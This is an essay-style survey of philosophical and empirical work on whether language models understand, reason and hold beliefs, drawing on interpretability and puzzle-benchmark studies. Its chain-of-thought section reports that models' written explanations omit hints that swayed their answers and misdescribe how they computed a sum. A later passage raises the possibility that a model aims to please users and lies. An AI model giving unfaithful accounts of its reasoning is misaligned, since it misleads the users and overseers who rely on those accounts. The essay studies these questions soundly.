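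Conceptual understanding involves connecting different appearances of the same thing. In 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a pattern of activity, which interpretability researchers call a feature, in their model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages, in indirect descriptions and in pictures. It reaches its strongest levels only for that bridge. When they set this feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." The feature therefore affects what the model writes and isn't just active when bridges come up.

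State-of-the-world understanding means connecting features into facts and keeping track of changes. The main example is a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. A legal move traps some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of past moves therefore doesn't directly show who holds a square. To rule out memorisation, the researchers left every game with a certain opening out of the training data, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The model still made legal moves in those games.

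In 2023, Li and colleagues trained probes to predict the contents of all 64 squares from the model's internal activity. Simple probes did badly, but more complex ones were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time. That left room for doubt, because a complex probe can extract information that the model doesn't represent in a usable form. Nanda and colleagues then found that simple probes succeed if the pieces are labelled "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of black and white. Both teams also altered the internal board, and the model then made moves that were legal only on the altered board. This is better evidence than a long run of legal moves, because it shows what the moves depend on.

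The Othello work also counts against Stokhof's claim that a model trained on random grammatical sentences would be structurally and functionally the same as one trained on real texts. Li and colleagues compared a model trained on random legal games with one trained on championship games. The first model's predicted moves depended only on the squares that made them legal, while the second's also depended on distant squares, as an expert's choice would. So a model's internal workings depend on what its training data are about. Bender and Koller could still say that nothing connects the internal board to real discs, but the model has clearly learned more than which moves tend to follow which.

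Principled understanding connects many facts through one rule. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on addition that starts again from zero at 113, as a clock starts again after 12. In this arithmetic, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. The network soon got all its training examples right but did badly on other sums, as one would expect if it had memorised the examples. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it suddenly began to get the other sums right.

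The researchers found that it had come to treat numbers as angles on a circle, so that adding two numbers meant adding two angles. To add a and b, it gives each possible answer c a score based on:

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Here k is how many times the circle turns as the numbers run from 0 to 113. For 55 + 71 and c = 13, a + b − c is 113. That makes a whole number of turns, so the score is 1, the highest possible. With k = 1, the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998, almost as high as the right answer. With k = 40, 14 would score about −0.61, but a fast circle gives high scores to other wrong answers. The network therefore combines five circles of different speeds, and only the right answer scores high on all of them. Beckmann and Queloz think this circuit meets the main conditions philosophers have set for explanatory understanding.

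That network only did addition, but researchers have since found similar mechanisms in general-purpose models. Queloz and Beckmann describe a 2026 study that found Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. To find the month eight months after June, the model turns June into 6, adds 8 to get 14, and converts that to February. In another study, researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the ribs, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances, partly through a feature for pre-eclampsia, a disorder not mentioned in the question. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model instead suggested asking about poor appetite, which fits an alternative diagnosis.

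### Taxis and planets

Othello and addition have exact rules and few possibilities, so they may be unusually easy to model. Vafa and colleagues (2024) tried a messier case by training a model on the turns that taxis took through Manhattan. The model learned to produce legal turns nearly all the time, but its routes sometimes implied streets that could not exist, and its performance fell sharply when the researchers forced it to make frequent detours. They concluded that the model was very far from having recovered the city's street map.

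In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues asked whether a model that predicts orbits has learned the law behind them. They trained it on simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the force between two bodies, which Newton's law gives as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. When they looked for a formula that fitted the model's predictions, they found one that looked nothing like Newton's, and it changed when they used a different sample of solar systems. They concluded that the model had picked up shortcuts that worked for its data rather than the law.

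What the orbit study shows about understanding depends on what the model was supposed to understand. Decades before Newton published his law of gravitation, Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of the planets. He didn't understand gravitation as Newton did, but it would be odd to say that he understood nothing about orbits. The study is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't require understanding the underlying law. Someone who thinks that understanding orbits means being able to predict them can accept this result and still say that the model understands orbits.

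The taxi study's conclusion now looks less secure. Queloz and Beckmann report that in 2026 they and Freitas recovered an accurate map of Manhattan from the same model's internal activity. They traced its errors to the signal for the taxi's position on the map, which became too weak on long trips and detours, so the model sometimes continued from the wrong intersection. If they are right, the impossible streets were evidence that the model used its map badly, not that it lacked one. The orbit researchers also based their conclusion on their model's outputs, so that model might conceivably contain something closer to Newton's law that the extra training failed to bring out, but anyone who believes this would have to find it in the model.

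### Many mechanisms at once

Beckmann and Queloz think it is a mistake to look for a single circuit that contains a model's understanding of a subject. Scientists look for a few principles that explain as much as possible, but nothing in ordinary training requires a model to use only one method. It ends up with many mechanisms of very different quality running side by side.

To add 36 and 59, for example, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one pathway that estimates the answer at somewhere near 92 and another that computes its last digit, 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it did the sum, the model describes the method taught in school, adding the ones, carrying and adding the tens, which is correct but isn't the method it used.

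Bad mechanisms can also override good ones. Researchers have found a circuit in a language model that correctly determines whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and other mechanisms that respond to whether the statements are plausible. As a result, the model is less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruits. Conversely, a version of GPT-2 reliably classified film reviews as positive or negative, but partly by relying on the actors' names. When researchers replaced an actor's name with that of an actor associated with the opposite kind of review, the classification often changed.

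Malcolm's problem of conflicting signs has already come up for models. The taxi model had an accurate map and still took impossible turns. In GPT-2, twenty searches for the circuit behind one task found several that had little in common, and each could do the task alone. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that when a good circuit is idle, another may be doing the task. They add that a crude shortcut doesn't show that the model lacks understanding, because a rough estimate can be part of a sound method, as it is when Claude adds numbers.

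### A concept rebuilt for machines

Because abilities that usually occur together in people often don't in models, Queloz and Beckmann propose a concept of understanding made for AI, based on what they take the ordinary concept to be for. In *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), they explain that people constantly need to know whom to trust and learn from. People want to find robust competence, the ability to succeed in varied and unfamiliar conditions. But they rarely see enough of someone's record to judge it directly, so they look for understanding instead, which a few good questions can often reveal.

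They argue that people who use AI need such a concept. A doctor who consults a model about a puzzling case may know that it scored 95% on a benchmark, but it could have used shortcuts that fail here. She would like to know how well it has done on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on the patient's disease, which is what she is asking the model to identify. So she needs to know how it reached its answer.

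Queloz and Beckmann say a model understands what it is doing in a given case when its output comes from "sound circuitry". Circuitry is sound to the extent that it mirrors the structure of the subject well enough to produce reliable answers. The case must also activate this circuitry correctly, and the circuitry must control the output. They distinguish the depth of a model's understanding, which depends on how accurate and general the circuitry is, from its hold, which depends on how reliably the circuitry controls the output. The taxi model's understanding of Manhattan was fairly deep but had a weak hold.

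This definition would help Ruth and Daniel, who disagreed about a model that found answers by matching words, even though they both knew how it worked. They would have to state the range of cases they mean and ask whether matching words is a sound method across that range. Matching words clearly isn't sound once the examiners reword the questions. Daniel could still say that the model understands the exam in its original wording, but he would have to state that limit every time.

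The definition seems to imply that a pocket calculator understands addition, unless it applies only to systems that learn. The calculator has circuitry that mirrors the structure of addition, that the keys activate correctly and that controls the display. Stokhof would object that the calculator lacks autonomy. Queloz and Beckmann could accept the result and say that the calculator's understanding has a very narrow scope, but many people will take the result as a sign that the definition leaves something out.

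The proposal is also in tension with its justification. If the ordinary concept is useful because understanding is easier to check than competence, a replacement should be easy to check too. But tracing circuits is slow and difficult, and the clearest results so far come from relatively small models. The doctor can't do it during an appointment, so she would have to rely on experts, who would have to show that their findings from the cases they studied also hold for hers.

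The new concept also serves only one of the two purposes that Queloz and Beckmann identify. It helps people decide when to trust an answer, but not whom to learn from. A teacher who understands addition can usually pass on the method she uses. Claude can teach the school method, but its answer will mislead a pupil who asks how Claude itself does the sum. Queloz and Beckmann accept this separation and hold that researchers must check explaining and doing separately. They present the result as a revision, so the objection that they have changed the subject becomes the question of whether a concept that keeps the link with trust but not with explanation is still a concept of understanding.

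Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer proposed in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2023) that there may be several kinds of understanding, suited to different problems as species are suited to different environments. Models that learn from enormous records may do best where such records exist and performance matters most, while human understanding, which relies on concepts and causes, may do best where people have little data but know how things work. They wanted researchers to study which kind suits which problem, instead of asking whether models have the human kind.

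This means nobody has to choose between the table of falling times and the formula for every purpose. But calling these things kinds of understanding implies that they share something. If they share robust competence, it is doubtful that the models of 2023 had any kind of understanding, because Mitchell and Krakauer themselves treated the models' brittleness as a key sign that they lacked it. If they share nothing in particular, "understanding" is more like "jade", one name for two minerals. People can keep using the word for both, but a doctor who hears that a model understands pre-eclampsia would need to ask which kind of understanding it has before relying on its diagnosis.

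## Reasoning

Many current models write a chain of thought before they answer. A doctor who asks one about a possible case of pre-eclampsia can therefore read what look like the steps to its diagnosis. If the diagnosis is right and the steps make sense, she will probably say that the model reasoned well. She may mean several things by that, and evidence for one may not settle whether the others are true.

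### Wet streets

The philosopher Paul Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, discusses a man who wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. The man knows that if it rained, the streets are wet. He concludes that they are wet and chooses his shoes accordingly. Someone who says that he reasoned may have any of these conditions in mind:

- The result condition: his conclusion follows from what he started with, or at least has good support from it.
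- The process condition: he reached the conclusion by way of those steps, so that they caused him to believe it.
- The taking condition: he drew the conclusion because he took his premises to support it.

A man who tosses a coin to decide whether the streets are wet may reach a conclusion that his evidence supports, but he didn't reach it because of the evidence. Boghossian's own example is of a depressive who thinks "I am having so much fun", which always makes him think that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought directly causes the second, yet he hasn't inferred anything. The second thought doesn't follow from the first, but that can't be the reason, because when people draw conclusions that don't follow, we often say that they reasoned badly, not that they didn't reason. Boghossian thinks the depressive hasn't made an inference because he lacks the attitude described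 in the taking condition.

Researchers can test the result condition with new problems whose answers they can check. To test the process condition, they have to change a step, either by editing the text a model writes or by altering its internal activity, and see whether the conclusion changes too. It is much less clear how to test the taking condition. One could ask the man why he thinks the streets are wet, and Boghossian accepts that his reply might be very good evidence of his reasons, though it can't be what makes them his reasons. A model's reply is weaker evidence, since Claude 3.5 Haiku described the method taught in school when asked about a sum it had done another way.

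### The regress

The taking condition has a well-known problem, which goes back to a dialogue Lewis Carroll published in 1895. Suppose that taking the premises to support the conclusion means also believing that if it rained, and if rain makes the streets wet, then the streets are wet. If the man needs this belief as a premise, he now has three premises, and he must take those three to support the conclusion. That requires a fourth premise, and so on without end, so he never reaches the conclusion.

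Perhaps he follows a rule instead, such as "from p, and if p then q, conclude q". This fits the taking condition well, because someone who follows a rule treats the circumstances as a reason to do what the rule requires. But to apply a rule, he seems to need to recognise that it covers the present case and conclude that he should act on it, and that inference would need another rule. An automatic process in his brain could apply the rule for him, but Boghossian objects that the reasoning would then be something that happened to the man rather than something he did.

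In a later paper, *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018), Boghossian thinks that both regresses can be stopped. A person can see that a conclusion follows without inferring that it does. A tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left can act on that intention when the ball arrives, without drawing any conclusion.

Others would rather give up the condition. The philosopher Crispin Wright (2012) reached this conclusion in his comment on Boghossian's first paper. Declan Smithies argues in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* that a person can infer a conclusion without representing in any way that the premises support it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum keep a weaker version of the condition in *Inferential Transitions*. They hold that a system implicitly takes the premises to support the conclusion if rules built into its architecture guide its steps from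 one sentence-like representation to another. On their view, whether a model meets the taking condition depends partly on its mechanisms, so interpretability research could help to show whether it does.

Boghossian rules machines out for another reason. He wants a notion of inference for epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. He says that inferring, in this sense, must make the premises a person's basis for the conclusion, and that other people must be able to judge that basis good or bad and hold the person responsible for reasoning well or badly. We don't hold machines responsible for their reasoning, he writes, though we might blame the people who design, build or use them.

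No test score could refute this, and a discovery about a model's circuits could do so only if it changed whom we hold responsible. But Boghossian says that he is choosing which notion to study, and he allows that other notions may fit what people call inference in machines. A programmer who says that a model inferred the cause of a bug does not necessarily contradict him. Two of the three features he describes can also be tested without the third. Researchers can test whether an answer depended on a given premise, and mathematicians can judge whether a model's argument is good.

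### Changing the numbers

Most experiments on reasoning in language models have measured results. Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published an influential early one, *GSM-Symbolic*, in 2024. They took 100 school arithmetic problems from a popular benchmark and made 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. The models' scores varied from version to version and usually fell when the numbers changed.

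The models' scores fell much further, by up to 65%, when researchers added a remark that made no difference to the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count, but some models subtracted the five.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically. They inferred this from the models' results, and it was a sensible guess, since a pupil who has followed the logic of a problem can usually solve it again with other numbers. But a wrong answer doesn't show by itself that no reasoning took place. A pupil who subtracts the small kiwis may have reasoned that the question wouldn't mention them unless they mattered.

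Those scores are now out of date, but models still make mistakes of this kind. Millière and Buckner note that models able to solve advanced mathematics problems can fail on variations of the trick question about whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on riddles and concluded that they respond to how a problem looks rather than to what it requires. The tests did not use the models' extended-thinking modes, so the result may not hold when a model first works through the riddle in writing.

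People's reasoning also depends on what a problem is about. Millière and Buckner describe experiments in which people more readily accepted an invalid argument if they believed its conclusion. People also find it easier to check whether a rule has been broken when the rule is about under-age drinking than when it is about letters and numbers. Language models show similar effects. So if being swayed by the subject matter meant that a system could not reason, people could not reason either.

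### Disks and boats

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Apple researchers, caused a larger dispute. It tested models on four puzzles that can be made harder without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

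Shojaee and colleagues gave puzzles to models that write a long chain of thought, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and to versions that answer directly. They collected 25 attempts per model at each level of difficulty and had a program check every move. The direct versions did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, and the chain of thought helped on harder ones. Beyond a certain puzzle size, both kinds of model failed almost completely. Just before that point, the chain-of-thought models began to write shorter chains, although they had room for longer ones.

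More surprisingly, models failed at about the same number of disks even when the researchers included the solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. And Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed at a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. In that puzzle, three actors and their three agents must cross in a boat that holds two, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless her own agent is present. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web has fewer worked examples of river crossings than of towers.

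Lawsen (2025) replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which blamed the design of the tests. He says the AI model Claude Opus wrote most of it. His clearest point was that river crossings with six or more pairs and a boat for three have no solution, yet the models scored zero for failing them. That is a serious error, but it doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs.

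Lawsen also argued that models cut long answers short. In one output, a model wrote that the pattern continued but "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". A move takes about ten tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for roughly twelve disks. Most models failed before nine disks, as Lawsen acknowledged, so they hadn't run out of space. He thought they stopped early because they misjudged how much they could write.

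He then asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. He ran only a few trials, and a model may have memorised the program because it is a standard exercise in programming courses. Still, a correct program is better evidence that a model has a method for the puzzle than a correct list of all 32,767 moves, which tests whether the model can keep carrying out the method.

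*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tried to separate these explanations. Given only river crossings that have a solution, models solved some with more than 100 pairs. For the tower, the study let Gemini 2.5 Pro work in smaller stages so that it didn't have to write the whole solution at once. According to The Decoder, this worked reasonably well up to seven disks but failed from eight on. So unsolvable puzzles accounted for much of the river-crossing collapse, but output limits did not fully explain the failures on the tower.

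In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, the psychologist Gary Marcus admits that many people also fail with eight disks. He replies that we build computers to do what people find tedious, and that a program solved this puzzle in 1957. That is a fair complaint about an expensive product, but failing the puzzle doesn't show that the product can't reason, or the people who fail couldn't reason either. Mirzadeh relied instead on the process condition. He told Marcus that the argument was not that the models have limits, but that, judging from their chains of thought, "their process is not logical and intelligent".

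### What a sudden collapse shows

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the approach with nine puzzles and six models, all newer than the ones Apple tested except Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-5 Pro succeeded in about 80% of its attempts and Gemini 3 Pro in over 70%. Both stayed reliable on river crossings as the puzzles grew. But only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 got past the third level of difficulty on the tower puzzle, and almost every model failed at Sudoku from the start. Average scores fell most between the third level and the fourth.

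Utsho and colleagues expected a system that really reasons to get worse gradually as puzzles grow, and one that matches patterns to collapse. But they also give a formula that suggests otherwise. If a solver gets each move right with probability p, its chance of completing the tower without a mistake is:

p^(2ⁿ − 1)

The table shows what happens to a careful solver who makes one mistake in every thousand moves.

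| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

This solver follows the same method throughout, yet adding seven disks takes it from near-certain success to near-certain failure. A sudden collapse is therefore poor evidence against reasoning. Where the mistakes occur is more informative. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but went wrong within 50 with twelve. Random slips at a constant rate wouldn't come earlier just because the tower was taller, so the model probably wasn't applying one method in the same way each time.

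Utsho and colleagues define reasoning as producing a series of valid steps from the starting position to the goal. This definition is exact, and a computer can check whether it is met, which is what Carnap wanted from an explication. But it covers only results. The short program that Lawsen asked for would meet it for any number of disks, yet hardly anyone would say that the program reasons.

If a solver's only problem is occasional slips, checking each move should fix it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the tower puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system asked a language model for one move at a time, discarded answers that showed signs of trouble, and collected votes until one move led by a set margin. If each vote is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, and a move must lead by four votes, the system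 makes a wrong choice about once in 96 million moves, even if all the wrong votes agree. Anyone who says that the system reasoned through the puzzle should say whether they mean the model, which only worked out the next move, or the model together with the filtering and voting.

Models have also improved quickly on other puzzles. According to *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro each tried 200 very hard Sudokus and 200 hard mazes in April 2026 and solved none. In October, on 50 of each, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54% of the Sudokus and GPT-6 Astra 68%, and each solved 26% of the mazes. Claude Opus 5.5 reached its output limit on 14 of the Sudokus, while only three of its answers broke the rules. Researchers therefore still have to distinguish failures caused by bad reasoning from those caused by output limits.

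### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Researchers can study how a model reaches an answer more directly by altering its internal activity. In 2025, the Anthropic researchers who traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's suggestion about pre-eclampsia also asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered Austin. The model might have learned to associate Dallas with Austin, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then found its capital.

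The researchers found activity in the model that represented Texas, although the question doesn't mention Texas. When they replaced it with activity that represented California, the model answered Sacramento. The answer therefore depended on an intermediate step, as the process condition requires. They also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, which operated alongside the two-step one, so the model was recalling an association and drawing a conclusion at the same time.

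Millière and Buckner make the process condition more precise with a distinction from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. When a model has learned to write "cat" after "Curiosity killed the", that step depends on those particular words, whereas the rule that takes us from "p" and "if p then q" to "q" works whatever p and q are about. On many accounts, reasoning needs steps of the second, more general kind.

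Small models can learn general steps of inference. In a 2025 experiment that Millière and Buckner describe, researchers trained a small model to read programs in which one variable takes its value from another. For example, if a is 5, b equals a and c equals b, then c is 5. Early in training the model relied on shortcuts tied to particular content. Later it developed a mechanism that traced a value back from variable to variable, whichever variables the program used. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce general steps of inference, but it doesn't show how much large commercial models rely on them. In models trained on ordinary text, general knowledge can override such a mechanism, as with the arguments about apples and institutions.

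### What the chain of thought leaves out

A chain of thought seems to make it easier to see how a model reached its answer. According to LaCroix and colleagues, the 2022 paper that popularised the method defined a chain of thought as intermediate reasoning steps "that lead to the final output". If "lead to" means more than "come before", this is a causal claim that researchers can test.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after worked examples in which the answer was always A. The models chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote explanations that justified it without mentioning the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

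These experiments show that a chain of thought can leave out something that affected the answer, but not that the steps it includes have no effect. A judge with a headache may sentence more harshly without mentioning the headache in her ruling, even though the legal arguments she gives also influenced her. Millière and Buckner add that writing out steps lets a model solve some problems it couldn't solve otherwise, because each step can use the results of earlier ones. In those cases, the written steps must contribute to the answer.

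The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues question what kind of work it does. Their case against calling the text reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. When a person works through a proof on paper, what each line means matters to the next line and to the conclusion.
2. A model's intermediate text can be invalid when its answer is right, and valid when its answer is wrong.
3. Models trained on invalid or meaningless intermediate text can do as well as models trained on correct steps, and sometimes better.
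4. So a plausible chain of thought is not reliable evidence that a model reached its answer by reasoning.

In one experiment behind this argument, researchers trained small models to solve mazes, using examples that gave a record of a search procedure before each solution. Some models learned from records that belonged to different mazes. They solved about as many mazes as models trained on the right records, and in some cases did better on unfamiliar ones.

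This is good evidence that intermediate text can help without meaning what it seems to mean. But small models trained only on mazes may use the text very differently from a large model already trained on English and mathematics. And even if a model's chain of thought is misleading evidence of how it reached its answer, the model might still reason internally, as it seems to do about Dallas. The doctor should therefore not assume that the symptoms listed in the chain of thought are the ones that led to the diagnosis. She could remove one of them from the case description and see whether the diagnosis changes.

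### New mathematics

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid of 100 points, spaced one unit apart, has 180 such pairs. Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n, and eventually stays below n raised to any fixed power greater than one. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

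By July, the AI model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao observed that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to be found by brute-force search. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis dates from 1859, bears on how the prime numbers are distributed, and was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

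The model's solution to the unit distance problem clearly meets the result condition. The conclusion is true, it follows from the axioms of mathematics, and nobody had known it. The model also did much more than produce a correct answer, because a proof sets out steps that mathematicians can check one by one. Those steps may not show how the model found the proof. Mathematicians also tidy up their proofs before publishing them, and the published version rarely shows how they first had the idea. But producing a long, valid and original proof would be very hard without some process that keeps track of what follows from what.

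These results also make it hard to maintain that models only recombine familiar patterns, unless "familiar" is defined very loosely. A model's proof combines known definitions and techniques, but so do most human proofs, and we don't conclude that mathematicians can't reason. The claim may instead be that models can solve only problems similar to those in their training data. That can be tested if similarity is judged before seeing whether the model succeeds, but if a problem counts as similar because a model solved it, no result could refute the claim.

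The narrower claim that familiarity affects how reliable a model is remains plausible. It would explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on tower puzzles than on river crossings, and why a model can solve hard problems but fail on a changed riddle. It doesn't imply that models never reason, since a barrister who argues well in court may also make a mistake when someone rewords a riddle she knows.

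Sceptics can accept the new proofs and still rely on the other conditions for reasoning. Mirzadeh criticised the models' process, Kambhampati and colleagues deny that the models' written steps reliably show that process, and Boghossian excludes machines whatever they prove. All three positions were in print before 2026, so none was invented to avoid admitting that a model had succeeded. But anyone who took mistakes about kiwis as evidence of a bad process should also take original proofs as evidence of a better one.

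### One word or several claims

None of this evidence seems to have changed what it takes to reason. Philosophers were already arguing about the taking condition, using examples such as children and birds, long before models could prove theorems. The experiments have given people more occasions to say which condition they mean. A student who proves a theorem can usually explain why each line follows, so we rarely have to decide whether "she reasoned it out" refers to the proof, to how she found it, or to her grasp of why it works. Because a model can produce the proof and then misdescribe how it found it, we have to say which of these we mean.

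In the invented case, Ruth and Daniel might disagree about whether the model reasons. If Daniel means that it reaches conclusions that follow, he can point to the proof. If Ruth means that its stated steps produced the conclusion, she can ask researchers to alter those steps and see whether the conclusion changes. Both could be right about the same model. If Ruth also requires the model to take its premises to support its conclusion, she has to say what that involves before anyone can test it. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, researchers could look for built-in rules of inference, but on Boghossian's, finding such rules would not show that the model meets this requirement.

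Boghossian's condition matters most when something goes wrong. A hospital can compare a model's diagnoses with what later happened to the patients and test whether a diagnosis depended on the blood pressure reading the model cited. But a patient harmed by a bad diagnosis will also want to know who is answerable for the reasoning behind it. For now that has to be the doctor, the hospital or the company that built the model.

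## Belief

When a model misdiagnoses a patient, it may have reasoned badly or reasoned well from a false belief about her. This distinction applies only if models have beliefs. Philosophers have stated the conditions for belief more precisely than those for understanding or reasoning, so it is easier to see which experiments are relevant to them.

### Four theories and a Valentine's Day party

A woman who thinks it is raining and wants to stay dry will take an umbrella. Dispositionalists hold that to have a belief is to be disposed to act in ways like this. On the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version, to believe that it is raining is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if it were raining and your other beliefs were true. Beliefs and desires have to be attributed together, because taking the umbrella does not by itself show what the woman believes or wants.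 She might think the day is dry and want to return the umbrella to a friend.

Interpretationists, such as Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that someone has beliefs and desires if her behaviour makes sense as that of a rational person who has them. Representationalists look at internal states instead. Fodor required that these states can be true or false, cause behaviour, and mostly obey common-sense generalisations like the one about umbrellas. Functionalists identify a belief by its role in the larger system, but disagree about where the description of that role should come from.

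In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply these theories to language agents, programs that add a memory and a planning routine to a language model. Their main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town that researchers built in 2023. One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The program recorded the agent's observations as English sentences in a file, and GPT-3.5 used the important ones to write a plan for each day. The agent invited every resident and asked what activities they would like.

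| Theory | What a belief requires | Do such agents have beliefs? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow dispositionalism | Dispositions to act and think in certain ways | Yes |
| Wide dispositionalism | The same, plus dispositions to have conscious experiences | Borderline at most, unless they are conscious |
| Interpretationism | Behaviour that makes sense as rational | Yes |
| Representationalism | Internal states that meet Fodor's conditions | Yes |
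| Functionalism based on everyday psychology | States with the role that common sense gives to belief | Yes |
| Functionalism based on human cognitive science | States with the role that belief has in human minds | Perhaps not |

Fodor's conditions are unusually easy to check here, because the agent's memories are sentences that anyone can read. The sentence about the party guided what the agent did for days, and it would have done so even in a file with a meaningless name like G0034. That is a reply to McDermott, who might object that a programmer who writes "You desire that" in a file has only chosen a suggestive label.

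In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal states that represent the world, by five standards taken from rival theories. They argue that these states carry information about the world, cause the model's outputs, take part in recognisable reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and arose through a process of selection, which for a model is its training. But beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and they leave open whether models have such dispositions, since a small change in a prompt can change what a model does. One reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs. Another is that the model has a constant aim, such as pleasing the user, and that its shifting statements are lies. Anyone who gives the second reply should say what pattern of statements would count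 against belief.

All three theories can accept every detail of the Othello experiment, but they treat the finding differently. When researchers altered the model's internal representation of the board, its moves changed to match. That is much of what a representationalist looks for. An interpretationist has no direct use for the finding, because he judges the moves by whether they serve a goal such as winning, however the model produced them. A wide dispositionalist still has no evidence of conscious experience.

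### Thermostats and buses

Some writers think we should ask what we gain by ascribing beliefs. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) wrote that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate if it gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful if it helps people understand the machine, predict it or repair it.

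McCarthy's best-known example is a thermostat, to which he ascribed only three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK. He admitted that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, so ascribing them is legitimate but barely useful. It was more useful when his house overheated upstairs. He asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that the rooms were cold, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. The fault was a stuck valve, so neither thermostat was mistaken.

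McCarthy proposed criteria for judging a whole set of beliefs ascribed to a machine. The beliefs should be fairly consistent, include some of their own obvious consequences, change sensibly as information comes in, and make the machine's actions look reasonable given its goals. Other things being equal, the smallest set is best, so we should ascribe no beliefs to a stone. He doubted that two very different sets would often do equally well, just as a reasonably long cryptogram rarely has two solutions.

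Dennett used "intentional stance" to mean predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He held that any system whose behaviour can be predicted well this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain that interpretationists like Dennett avoid counting thermometers as believers by also requiring that the stance explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. This makes something like McCarthy's usefulness part of what it takes to have a belief. It also seems to imply that a model could lose its beliefs because engineers had found a better explanation of it, without any change inside the model.

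Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, extend this approach to understanding. If we see a man running towards a bus stop, we suppose that he wants to catch the bus, and we can predict that he will wave to the driver even if we know nothing about his brain. On their view, it is reasonable to treat a model as understanding when this helps us in the same way, for example to phrase a request or explain an error. Attributing mental states would not help much with landing a Mars rover, for which physical models work better. Scientists may also have reason not to treat a model as understanding, if talk of mental states in models fits badly with research that ties mental states to the brain. An office manager could then be right to treat a model as understanding even if a neuroscientist is right not to.

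They argue partly that nobody can observe mental states from outside, in people or in machines, so we can judge only by behaviour. This is less convincing for models, because researchers can record and alter their internal activity. A description can also be useful without being true, since a navigator may find it convenient to treat the sun as circling the earth. A pragmatist can answer that there is no fact about mental states beyond how useful it is to ascribe them. Either way, it would help to know how useful the ascriptions are.

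### One number behind sixteen answers

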